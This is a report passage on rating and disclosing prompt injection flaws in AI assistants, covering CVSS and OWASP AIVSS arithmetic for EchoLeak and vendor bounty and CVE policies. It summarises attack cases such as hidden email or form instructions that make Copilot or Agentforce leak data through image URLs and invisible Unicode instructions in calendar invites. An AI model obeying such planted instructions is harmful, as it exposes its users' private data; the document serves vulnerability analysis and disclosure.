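Even the same rule can produce different totals. Vuln.today listed 17 records under CWE-1427 in November 2026, when CIRCL listed 29.

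None of these figures gives the total number of prompt injection vulnerabilities. The 29 records under CWE-1427 leave out flaws that CNAs filed elsewhere, and Maugeri's 670 adversarial flaws include other kinds of attack. To get a reliable count, someone would have to read the advisories behind the records, and even those might not reveal the cause of flaws described as briefly as GitLab's.

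## Why do CVSS scores for the same AI flaw differ?

The record for EchoLeak has two CVSS 3.1 scores, 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the NVD. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagreed about two of the eight ratings that go into the score. A third scorer could dispute two more and arrive at 5.3 ("medium").

### How CVSS 3.1 turns ratings into a score

A CVSS 3.1 base score combines eight metrics. The scorer picks one option for each, and every option except those for scope has a fixed weight. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated scoring, lists the weights used below.

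| Metric | What it rates | Options and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.50 if scope is changed) |
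| User interaction (UI) | Whether anyone other than the attacker has to take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses from one security authority to another | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* page gives the formula. In the version below, "loss" stands for what the NVD calls the base impact sub-score.

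- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact, scope unchanged = 6.42 × loss
- Impact, scope changed = 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)¹⁵
- Score, scope unchanged = impact + exploitability
- Score, scope changed = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

The scorer caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. A flaw with no impact scores 0 no matter how easy the attack is. Changed scope raises the score through both the impact formula and the multiplier of 1.08.

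### The two EchoLeak scores

GCVE's copy of the record contains both vectors. Microsoft and the NVD agreed that the attack works over a network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges or user interaction, so both scores have the same exploitability value of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. They also agreed that the loss of confidentiality is high and availability is unaffected.

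The NVD chose unchanged scope and no loss of integrity. The combined loss is then 0.56, and the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. Adding exploitability gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft rated the scope as changed and the integrity loss as low. The impact sub-score is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or 0.6568, and the changed-scope formula converts this to an impact of about 4.72. Adding exploitability gives 8.60, and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

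The other scores in this table come from changing one or two ratings at a time.

| Ratings | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's | 3.9 | 4.7 | 9.3, critical |
| Microsoft's, with no integrity loss | 3.9 | 4.0 | 8.6, high |
| Microsoft's, with interaction required | 2.8 | 4.7 | 8.2, high |
| Microsoft's, with high complexity | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7.5, high |
| The NVD's | 3.9 | 3.6 | 7.5, high |
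| The NVD's, with low integrity loss | 3.9 | 4.2 | 8.2, high |
| The NVD's, with interaction required | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.5, medium |
| The NVD's, with interaction required and high complexity | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.3, medium |

Scope affects the score more than integrity does here. Switching only the scope to changed in the NVD's ratings would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, while switching only the integrity loss to low would raise it to 8.2. Two scorers can also reach the same number for different reasons. Someone who agreed with Microsoft's ratings but rated attack complexity high instead of low would publish 7.5, the same score as the NVD.

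Customers may see different scores depending on where they look. GCVE's copy of the NVD data labels the NVD's score "primary" and Microsoft's "secondary", but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows only the 9.3.

### Does asking Copilot a question count as user interaction?

The victim of EchoLeak does nothing careless. People buy Copilot to ask it questions, and anyone who uses it regularly will sooner or later ask one that retrieves the attacker's email. The label "zero-click" also suggests that no interaction is needed.

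But the user interaction metric has no exception for ordinary or likely actions. If nobody asks a question, Copilot never retrieves the email and no data leaves the company. Scorers of conventional web flaws usually rate interaction as required when a victim has to visit a malicious page, even though visiting web pages is ordinary behavior. GitLab and the NVD both rated interaction as required for the prompt injection in GitLab.

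"Required" is therefore the better rating for EchoLeak. "None" would suit an assistant that reads and acts on each message as it arrives, without being asked.

### Is the model a separate security authority?

A security authority is the part of a system that decides who may access which resources. Scope changes if a flaw in a component under one authority harms something under another. In an article for IBM, Cobb (2015) gives the example of a web server flaw that affects the browsers of people who connect to the server.

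EchoLeak leaves scope unchanged if the same Microsoft 365 access rules govern both Copilot and the stolen documents, because both are then under one authority. One could argue that scope changes because the flaw is in the model and the documents are somewhere else. However, the model doesn't control access to the documents. It receives whatever Copilot's search retrieves, and that search follows the employee's permissions.

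Microsoft's rating is easier to defend if the vulnerable component is the whole Copilot application. Mail, files and Teams are separate services that Copilot reads, and each may enforce its own access rules. The published record doesn't explain Microsoft's rating, so an outsider can't tell which boundary Microsoft had in mind.

According to the CVSS 3.1 *User Guide*, FIRST had already tried to clarify the scope metric by rewriting its explanation and the definitions of vulnerable and impacted components. This helps only if the scorer knows where each component begins and ends, and the boundaries in an AI application can be drawn in many places. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight boundaries in a single healthcare assistant.

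Unchanged scope is the simpler reading for a Microsoft assistant that reads Microsoft 365 data with the employee's own permissions. The case for changed scope is much stronger for ShadowLeak, in which OpenAI's agent took data from a Gmail inbox, because OpenAI and Google have separate access controls.

### Is a manipulated answer a loss of integrity?

In EchoLeak, a stranger partly controls the answer an employee receives. The answer contains an image the employee didn't ask for, and it omits the stranger's email from its sources. Microsoft's integrity rating of "low" is reasonable if the answer is itself information that Copilot should protect. The NVD's rating of "none" is reasonable if integrity covers only information that existed before the attack, because the attack doesn't change any email, file or setting. Microsoft's one-sentence description mentions only disclosure, so a reader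 has no reason from it to choose anything but "none".

INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* explains that CVSS 3.1 counts only the harm that results from a successful exploit. It is still unclear whether the altered answer should count, because it is both the means of the theft and one of its results.

If every manipulated answer counts as a loss of integrity, nearly every prompt injection involves one, because the attack works by changing the output. The integrity rating would then do little to distinguish one flaw from another. A narrower test would count only altered content that someone could rely on. A false bank account number in a summary would meet that test, but the address of an image probably would not.

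But FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* bases the score on the reasonable worst case, not on the published demonstration. An attacker who can add an image and suppress a source could probably also change a figure, which supports Microsoft's "low".

EchoLeak would score 7.1 if it were rated as requiring user interaction, leaving scope unchanged and causing low integrity loss. Neither Microsoft nor the NVD published that score, although each chose one of the two disputed impact ratings used to calculate it.

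### Attacks that work only some of the time

The same injected email may work once and fail the next time, because the application usually picks each token partly at random. CVSS has no metric for success rate, and the closest is attack complexity. "Low" means the attacker can expect repeated success, and "high" means success depends on something the attacker doesn't control. An attack that works 7% of the time fits neither option well.

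A low success rate offers little protection when an attacker can keep retrying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 7%, that chance is about 52% for 10 attempts, 77% for 20 and 95% for 42.

Attempts are often not independent. Suppose the 7% is an average over two equal groups of users, and each attempt works 14% of the time against one group and never against the other. Twenty attempts against a randomly chosen user would then have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. If 7% of users are always vulnerable and the rest never are, twenty attempts against one person are no more likely to succeed than one. Anthropic's tests, described earlier, suggest that targets differ in this way.

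Retries can also change the odds of success. The vendor might notice the first few failures and block the sender, or the attacker might learn from them and write a better message. If the developer has turned off the random choice of tokens, sending the same prompt again will usually produce the same result.

An EchoLeak email does nothing until an employee asks the assistant a question that retrieves it, so sending twenty emails does not give the attacker twenty attempts. But the attacker can send the same email to everyone in the company and needs only one person's assistant to follow its instructions.

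Microsoft and the NVD both rated attack complexity as low, and CVSS 3.1 partly supports this rating. INCIBE explains that scorers should assume the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target's weaknesses, including its default defences, so the work of learning how Microsoft's classifier behaved does not justify a high rating. However, an attack can still fail by chance even when the attacker has that knowledge, and CVSS does not set a success rate below which complexity becomes high.

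For an attack like EchoLeak, low complexity is the better choice if an attacker can easily keep sending emails. High complexity would be easier to justify if a single failed attempt alerted the defender. The score of 5.3 therefore depends on an assumption about retries that its vector doesn't include.

Changing the model can also change an attack's success rate. The CVSS 3.1 *User Guide* allows separate base scores for different versions or platforms of one product, so a vendor could score two installed releases separately if they came with different models. But Copilot has no version number that customers can see, so they would not know which score applied to them.

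### What CVSS 4.0 changes

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in 2023. Three of its changes bear directly on the EchoLeak dispute.

CVSS 4.0 splits attack complexity in two. Attack complexity now covers the work of getting past built-in defences, and a new metric, attack requirements, covers the conditions in the target that an attack depends on. These include cases where an attack may need several tries because the attacker doesn't fully control the outcome. A scorer could therefore record Microsoft's classifier under attack complexity and the model's unpredictability under attack requirements.

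User interaction now has three options. "Passive" covers ordinary actions by a victim who doesn't knowingly engage with the attack, such as viewing a page with malicious content. "Active" covers deliberate steps, such as importing a particular file or accepting a security warning. An employee who asks Copilot an unrelated question fits "passive" well.

CVSS 4.0 also drops the Scope metric. Scorers instead rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system and once for any subsequent systems the attack reaches.

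INCIBE listed EchoLeak's CVSS 4.0 score as pending, and the November 2026 copy of the record at GCVE still had none. If the only impact is a high loss of confidentiality in the vulnerable system, and every difficulty rating is the most favourable to the attacker, CVSS 4.0 gives a score of 8.7. Changing user interaction from "none" to "passive" lowers it to 7.1, a drop of 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the interaction choice in the NVD's version of the 3.1 score.

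Scoring attack complexity and attack requirements separately makes little difference to the final score. Rating either one as an obstacle lowers the 8.7 to 8.2, and rating both as obstacles still gives 8.2. An attack that has to defeat a classifier and also get lucky therefore scores the same as an attack that faces only one of those obstacles, although their vectors differ. Attack requirements is also a yes-or-no metric, so an attack that works once in three attempts and one that works once in three hundred can have the same vector.

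CVSS 4.0 dropped the Scope metric, but scorers can still disagree about boundaries. They have to decide whether the stolen documents belong to Copilot or to a subsequent system, and the same loss adds less to the score if they assign it only to the subsequent system. They can also still disagree about integrity, because CVSS 4.0 doesn't specify whether a generated answer is information that the product should protect.

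The default values are deliberately severe. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, a scorer who has no information about current threats or a particular organisation uses the values that produce the highest severity. Users can then lower the score. Supplemental metrics provide extra information but don't affect the score.

### Studies that apply CVSS to attacks on language models

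Bahar and Wazan scored individual attacks on language models with CVSS 3.1 and found too little variation in the metrics to tell the attacks apart, according to Nagaraja and Bahsi. Many prompt injections work over a network, need no privileges and have low complexity, so the formula can only give them an exploitability score of 3.9 or 2.8, depending on whether they need user interaction. Microsoft gave a later information disclosure flaw in Copilot the same vector as EchoLeak, and therefore the same 9.3, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025).

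This complaint is the opposite of the one about EchoLeak. Different scorers can give the same flaw different scores, while a single scorer gives different flaws the same score.

Nagaraja and Bahsi try to recover the missing variation by scoring whole attack paths. For their healthcare assistant, they considered three harmful outcomes: interference in medical procedures, leaked patient records and loss of service. For each outcome, they drew a tree of the steps that could lead to it. To leak records, for example, an attacker might have to take over a user's session or intercept the traffic before injecting a prompt.

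They gave each step CVSS 3.1 exploitability ratings, based on a comparable CVE where one existed and on explicit assumptions where none did. They then combined the ratings along each path, with different rules for alternative steps and for steps that must all succeed. They rated impact only for the final outcome. A defence such as stronger login checks changes the ratings of the step it protects, so a developer can see which defence makes the whole path hardest to exploit.

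They found that conventional attacks, attacks on the model and manipulated prompts often passed through the same few points. This helps a developer decide where to spend money. It is less useful to two organisations that disagree about a published flaw, because each would have to rate every step, and the steps specific to language models are the ones without a comparable CVE.

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 papers, gave each type of threat a severity level, and considered which types apply to chatbots, agents and other uses. A severity level for prompt injection in general can help a developer plan, but it can't show whether a flaw in one company's assistant is worse than a flaw in another's.

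### Disagreement about ordinary bugs

Scorers also disagree about conventional software. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite a study by Wunder and colleagues in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. Participants had particular trouble with the Attack Vector and Privileges Required metrics. Since individual scorers are inconsistent, it is unsurprising that organisations' scores differ.

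The NVD also compares its ratings with those of individual CNAs. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 05/02/2025* (2025) reports 63.7% agreement, apparently from 204 matches among 320 ratings across 40 records. For one of those flaws, CVE-2024-10276, VulDB and the NVD agreed on five of the eight metrics but differed on privileges, scope and confidentiality. The NVD said it rated scope differently because its analyst had found that a security boundary was crossed.

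Microsoft and the NVD agreed on six of the eight ratings for EchoLeak, or 75%, which is a higher share than the NVD and VulDB usually agreed on in the sampled records. One flaw isn't enough to show whether scorers disagree more about AI products than about conventional ones. To find out, researchers would need to have the same people score a set of AI flaws and a set of conventional flaws described in similar detail.

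The amount of detail in a vulnerability's description may matter as much as the type of product. Jafarikhah and colleagues had six language models predict CVSS 3.1 ratings for more than 31,000 CVEs using only their descriptions. They treated the ratings in the CVE records as correct, so the results measure agreement with the original scorers. The baseline is the success rate of always choosing the most common option.

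| Metric | GPT-5's accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Attack complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |
| Privileges required | 71.6% | 49.5% |

GPT-5 was barely better at predicting complexity than a program that always answered "low", and its gain for scope was also modest. User interaction was much easier to predict, which suggests that descriptions of ordinary bugs usually indicate whether a victim has to do something. The six models tended to make mistakes on the same CVEs, so combining their answers helped only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute many of the errors to descriptions that were ambiguous or lacked context.

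Readers can't tell from EchoLeak's one-sentence description whether an employee has to ask a question, whose access rules protect the data or how the answer changes.

Other rating schemes can also give the same flaw different ratings. CISA answers a short set of questions about many vulnerabilities to help organisations decide how quickly to act. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA rated EchoLeak's technical impact as "partial" on 11 June 2025. Three days later, CISA's rating was "total", according to GCVE.

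### FIRST's answer: severity is not risk

FIRST's 3.1 specification presents the base score as a measure of severity, which is different from risk. This difference answers some complaints about EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the service before it published the record, so a critical score didn't mean that customers were in critical danger when it appeared. Microsoft's full vector also records that exploit code was unproven and an official fix was available. STAR Labs calculates that these two additions lower the later Copilot flaw's score from 9.3 to 8.1, and the same calculation applies to EchoLeak. But GCVE and INCIBE both display the 9.3 base score.

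A separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 it gave EchoLeak 7.2%, higher than about 94% of other CVEs. STAR Labs lists 0.5% for the later flaw, which has the same CVSS vector. The two estimates may be from different dates, and a forecast is hard to interpret for a flaw that the vendor has already fixed on its own servers. But they illustrate FIRST's point that equally severe flaws aren't necessarily equally likely to be exploited.

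However, FIRST's distinction doesn't explain why Microsoft and the NVD disagreed, since both were measuring severity with the same version of CVSS. It also doesn't fully settle how to treat an attack's probability of success. The severity score already includes the difficulty of an attack through attack complexity and user interaction, and both are closely related to how reliably an exploit works, even if FIRST could say that a success rate belongs to risk.

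### OWASP's proposed alternative

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The security company Spektion still described that version as current in mid-2026.

AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to how capable the agent is. OWASP argues that a SQL injection flaw in a passive reporting tool becomes far more dangerous in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

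The scorer rates ten characteristics of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. The calculation then has two steps:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

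One of OWASP's worked examples is a prompt injection that gradually changes an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate results. Its CVSS 4.0 score is 2.1, and the ten factors add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98, which raises the final score to 7.1 and the severity rating from low to high.

OWASP's CVSS score in this example is open to dispute. OWASP rates user interaction as "active" because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but the metric measures whether anyone other than the attacker has to take part. With user interaction set to "none", the CVSS score would be 6.3 and the AIVSS score 8.6.

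Scoring EchoLeak requires settling its CVSS 4.0 rating, including the dispute about user interaction, and then rating the ten factors. Both columns of ratings below are defensible interpretations of OWASP's scale.

| Factor | Lower rating | Higher rating | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 0.5 | Copilot only answers questions, but the data left without anyone's approval |
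| Tools | 0 | 0.5 | Copilot only reads, but its answer could trigger an outgoing request |
| Natural language | 0.5 | 1 | Is a search for an answer a form of action? |
| Use of context | 0.5 | 1 | Are mail, files and chats a narrow or a broad source? |
| Unpredictability | 0.5 | 1 | Do safeguards that failed still count as strict? |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 1 | Logs may exist, but they may not explain why the model obeyed |
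| Memory | 0.5 | 1 | The conversation ends, but the malicious email stays in the mailbox |
| Changing identity | 0 | 0.5 | Copilot uses the rights of whichever employee is asking |
| Work with other agents | 0 | 0 | None |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | None |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **6.5** | |

The threat multiplier is the easiest input to agree on. Ravia's account is a detailed walkthrough, so the multiplier is 0.97. A mitigation factor of 1 then gives the following results.

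| CVSS 4.0 score | Factors total 2.5 | Factors total 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 (passive interaction) | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| 8.7 (no interaction) | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The researchers got past all of Microsoft's protections, so one scorer could call the protections ineffective and keep the factor at 1. Another could call them incomplete and use 0.83, which lowers the 7.8 to 6.5. The possible scores then run from 6.5 (medium) to 9.5 (critical), a 3-point range, compared with the 1.6-point gap between the two CVSS scores.

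AIVSS narrows the gap between scorers who agree on all ten factors but start from different CVSS scores. Starting scores of 7.1 and 8.7, for example, lead to results at most 1.2 points apart in the table. The uplift moves every score part of the way towards 10, so lower scores rise more. This would happen with any pair of scores, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that the scorers have resolved their dispute about user interaction.

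The same effect makes it harder to tell flaws apart. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten are rated critical. Bahar and Wazan complained that CVSS scores already varied too little. With the factors from OWASP's prompt injection example, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would get an AIVSS score of 6.3.

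It is also unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the attack. OWASP's scale rates the agent's capabilities, such as broad access to tools, but some ratings in the worked examples depend on what the attack used. In one example, OWASP gives natural language a 0 because the attacker tampered with code, not because the agent lacks a language interface. In another, OWASP gives an agent the full point for self-modification because the agent retrieves text from a poisoned database. The scale reserves that point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Copilot also retrieves text from sources that an attacker can influence, so a scorer who followed the second example would add a full point to both totals for EchoLeak.

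OWASP advises users to compare severity bands rather than decimal places, but EchoLeak's possible scores fall into three bands. The individual factor ratings may be more useful than the total, because a developer can act on a rating that shows broad access to tools whether the final score is 7.8 or 8.9. OWASP suggests that when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, developers should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before they work on the underlying bug.

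## Which reports do AI vendors accept, and which of them receive a CVE ID?

Vendors usually score a flaw only after accepting a report of it. They first decide whether the report describes a security vulnerability, a safety problem or expected behaviour, and if it is a vulnerability, whether to give it a CVE ID. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all separate jailbreaks from security flaws, and all three accept reports of prompt injections that steal data. They differ on which team handles those reports and on whether a flaw fixed on the vendor's own servers needs a public record.

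### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft sorts incoming reports with a "bug bar", a set of tables that lists a severity for each type of flaw. In its 2023 post *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, Microsoft added types specific to AI, including "command injection", its name for instructions that make a model depart from its intended behaviour.

Microsoft chose that name over "prompt injection" to make clear that being able to put text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does. Adding irrelevant information would not count, but an instruction that made the model perform a completely different task would. Microsoft treated a report as out of scope if only the attacker saw the result. This choice of name probably explains why Microsoft's records for EchoLeak and later Copilot flaws use "command injection".

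Microsoft's current classification uses the term "prompt injection" and is stricter than the earlier one, because the injected instructions must now cause unintended output that has a specific security impact. The flaw is Critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without user interaction. It is Important if the victim has to click something. Microsoft lists influence over only the model's output as a separate kind of impact.

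The test has therefore changed from what the model did to what the attacker gained. Suppose a stranger's email makes an assistant answer an employee's question with a poem. A report of this could have passed the 2023 test, because the assistant performed a completely different task from the one requested and another user saw the result. Under the current test, it would probably count only as influence over the output.

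Microsoft has also narrowed its list of vulnerability types. In 2023, the list included system prompt extraction, with a severity that depended on how confidential the prompt was. Microsoft now explicitly excludes it. CVE-2026-126767, the REMS flaw that let a user read a hidden system prompt, would therefore not have qualified at Microsoft, although another CNA gave it an ID.

The 2023 version also covered poisoned models and poisoned training data, which the current one does not list. Microsoft removed this category from its rewards on 16 September 2025 to match the classification, according to the revision history of its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which helps to date the change. A poisoned model may still fit an older category, since Microsoft had already said that directly altering a model's stored weights was ordinary tampering.

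Microsoft lists harmful content in a separate table, which covers material such as hate speech, election falsehoods and weapons information that is not readily available. It decides only whether each report is in scope and does not assign a severity. Researchers submit most of these reports through the same portal as security flaws but label them "AI derived harm".

### What the Copilot bounty leaves out

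Microsoft's bounty for consumer Copilot pays between $250 and $30,000. The standard maximum is $8,000 for manipulating a model's response and $30,000 for code injection. Microsoft usually pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, a leaked system prompt, or a model that only appears to run code. It also excludes types of flaw that it is already developing a broad defence against.

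Some of these exclusions can apply to real vulnerabilities, including those that are already known and those that are part of a problem Microsoft is trying to solve across all its products. Researchers may still receive public credit if an unpaid report leads to a fix.

In early 2026, Microsoft ran a separate month-long bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, open only to participants in a hacking event. The bounty also excluded flaws in agents that users had built insecurely. That limit is reasonable if a customer gave an agent far more access than it needed, but it is harder to apply if the customer accepted Microsoft's default settings, which CNAs are supposed to examine under the CVE rules.

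In its consumer bounty rules, Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. But OpenAI's CVE policy excludes problems with model behaviour, so if a researcher reports only that the model obeyed the wrong person, both companies could reject the report. A researcher who shows that Copilot sent out someone's mail has a much better chance of having the report accepted, because it describes a failure in Microsoft's product.

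Microsoft asks researchers to include the conversation ID, which could help its staff examine an attack that fails when they repeat it. But a flaw earns a reward only if it is reproducible on the latest version.

### Google's distinction between content and harm

In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a dedicated bounty for flaws in Google's AI products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, though Google still wants them reported as content problems.

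Other accounts seem to contradict this. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of prompt injections that qualify: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes the most serious of the programme's eight categories as attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact".

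The accounts are consistent if Google excludes injections that only change what the model writes and accepts those that affect a victim. That rule would be close to Microsoft's current test. Under it, a researcher who reports only "prompt injection" may have described an excluded issue, while one who demonstrates that the injection can unlock a door has described a serious flaw.

After the first year of its earlier AI bounty, Google gave its reasons for excluding jailbreaks in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Jailbreaks are also hard to compare, because two prompts with different wording might exploit the same weakness or two different ones. This is awkward for a programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw.

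The second reason is about running a bounty fairly. It has little bearing on whether a flaw should get a CVE ID, because the CVE Program doesn't pay reporters and has its own counting rules for duplicates.

Google's general rules on abuse, the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, also distinguish security vulnerabilities from abuse risks. In a March 2025 version, a security vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, while an abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature and calls for protections against misuse at scale. Prompt injection fits both descriptions. The model's tendency to follow instructions in ordinary language is inherent in the product, but a chat window that loads an attacker's image is a loophole that a programmer can close.

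### OpenAI's two channels

OpenAI's CVE policy, dated 20 November 2025, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses". It covers technical flaws only if people outside the company's standard internal security processes discover them. A flaw must also be exploitable and important to receive a CVE ID. OpenAI does not assign IDs for misconfigurations, informational findings or fixes that only add another layer of defence.

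OpenAI also rewards reports of safety and abuse issues that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* nevertheless lists prompt injection by a third party and data theft as examples. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI as aiming to prevent misuse that could cause "tangible harm".

A flaw that lets someone steal private messages meets the CVE definition of a vulnerability whichever team handles the report. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a report that starts in the safety programme can still become a security case. If it stays in the safety programme, OpenAI may fix the problem and pay the finder without anyone considering a CVE ID.

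### When hosted services get an ID

Microsoft used to assign CVE IDs to cloud flaws only when it wanted someone else to act. Its *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) traces this practice to a 2019 CVE rule that allowed an ID for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to help resolve it. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would assign IDs to critical cloud flaws even when customers did not need to act.

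Google Cloud made a similar commitment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* includes an example from July 2026, CVE-2026-14934, which Google had already fixed. The flaw could have let an attacker take over another customer's code repository in services including BigQuery. Because the commitment comes from Google Cloud, it does not clearly extend to the consumer Gemini app.

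OpenAI generally assigns CVE IDs for software it distributes but generally does not reserve them for server-side issues. This policy is in tension with rule 4.2.3, under which a CNA cannot refuse an ID solely because a flaw involves cloud or AI technology. Refusing IDs for all server-side flaws would probably break the rule, but the word "generally" in OpenAI's policy leaves room for exceptions.

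At least one hosted OpenAI product has a CVE record. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* includes CVE-2025-7021 in Operator, an agent that OpenAI offered as a web service. The flaw let an attacker display a fake full-screen browser and capture what the user typed, such as a password. The record dates from July 2025, four months before OpenAI's policy.

The answers below apply the three companies' policies to two simplified reports.

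| | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot and only that user sees the result | Not a security flaw, but possibly a content issue | Outside the AI bounty, but welcome as a content report | Outside the CVE policy |
| Hidden text makes a hosted assistant send a victim's mail to a stranger | Critical, or Important if the victim has to click | Qualifies for the AI bounty | Safety programme, unless staff move it to security |
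| CVE ID for the mail theft after a fix on the vendor's servers | Yes, if Microsoft rates it critical | Yes, if it is a critical Google Cloud flaw | Generally no |

Anthropic became a CNA later than the other three. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, dates the designation to 28 July 2026. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* had already counted 27 CVEs associated with the company by 12 May, the first from August 2025, so other CNAs must have assigned those IDs. The count does not show how Anthropic would treat a prompt injection that it could fix on its own servers.

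### Fixed with an ID

The command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, runs on the developer's own computer in a sandbox that is supposed to limit which files it can change. CVE-2025-59532, published in September 2025, records a bug in how Codex set those limits. Codex could treat a folder chosen by the model as the place it was allowed to write, even if the folder was outside the user's project. OpenAI fixed the bug in version 0.39.0.

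This is close to an ideal case for the CVE system, even though a language model chose the folder. The product had a stated boundary, ordinary code failed to enforce it, and users had a version number to check. The case also fits the policy OpenAI published two months later, because users had to install the fix.

Microsoft has given CVE IDs to flaws that customers could not patch. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that the security company Varonis reported. The attack combined a prompt injection with two conventional web flaws, and one click by the victim could expose emails, security codes and files. Microsoft fixed this chain of flaws, which has the ID CVE-2026-42824.

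Varonis called the flaw critical, but Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium) because the victim had to click. Microsoft had promised CVE IDs only for critical cloud flaws. It may have rated this flaw higher on its own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS, or it may assign IDs to more flaws than it promised to.

Another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-26133, let hidden instructions in emails and files alter the summaries that users read. PT Security's *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) lists it with a CVSS score of 7.1, with user interaction required, unchanged scope and low integrity impact. Neither of EchoLeak's scorers chose this combination.

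### Fixed without one

In July 2025, Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. An attacker could put instructions in a public form that businesses use to collect sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent would follow the instructions and send customer data out in an image URL.

The image came from a domain on Salesforce's approved list. Salesforce had let the domain's registration expire, and Noma bought it for about five dollars. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, in September, began blocking agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Noma scored the flaw 9.4, but it does not appear to have a CVE ID.

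GeminiJack, the data leak in Google's enterprise search assistant that Google addressed by separating two products, also seems to have no CVE ID. The assistant belongs to Google Cloud, which has promised to assign IDs to critical flaws, but Google may not have rated this one as critical.

Salesforce and Google each made their fix on their own servers. OpenAI has stated in writing that it generally doesn't assign CVE IDs for this reason. Salesforce and Google may have reasoned the same way, but that is only an inference.

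### Declined

In September 2025 the security company FireTail reported that Gemini would follow instructions written in invisible Unicode characters. A calendar invitation could look normal to its recipient while giving Gemini different details about the meeting. Google declined to treat this as a security bug because an attacker could exploit it only by deceiving a person (social engineering).

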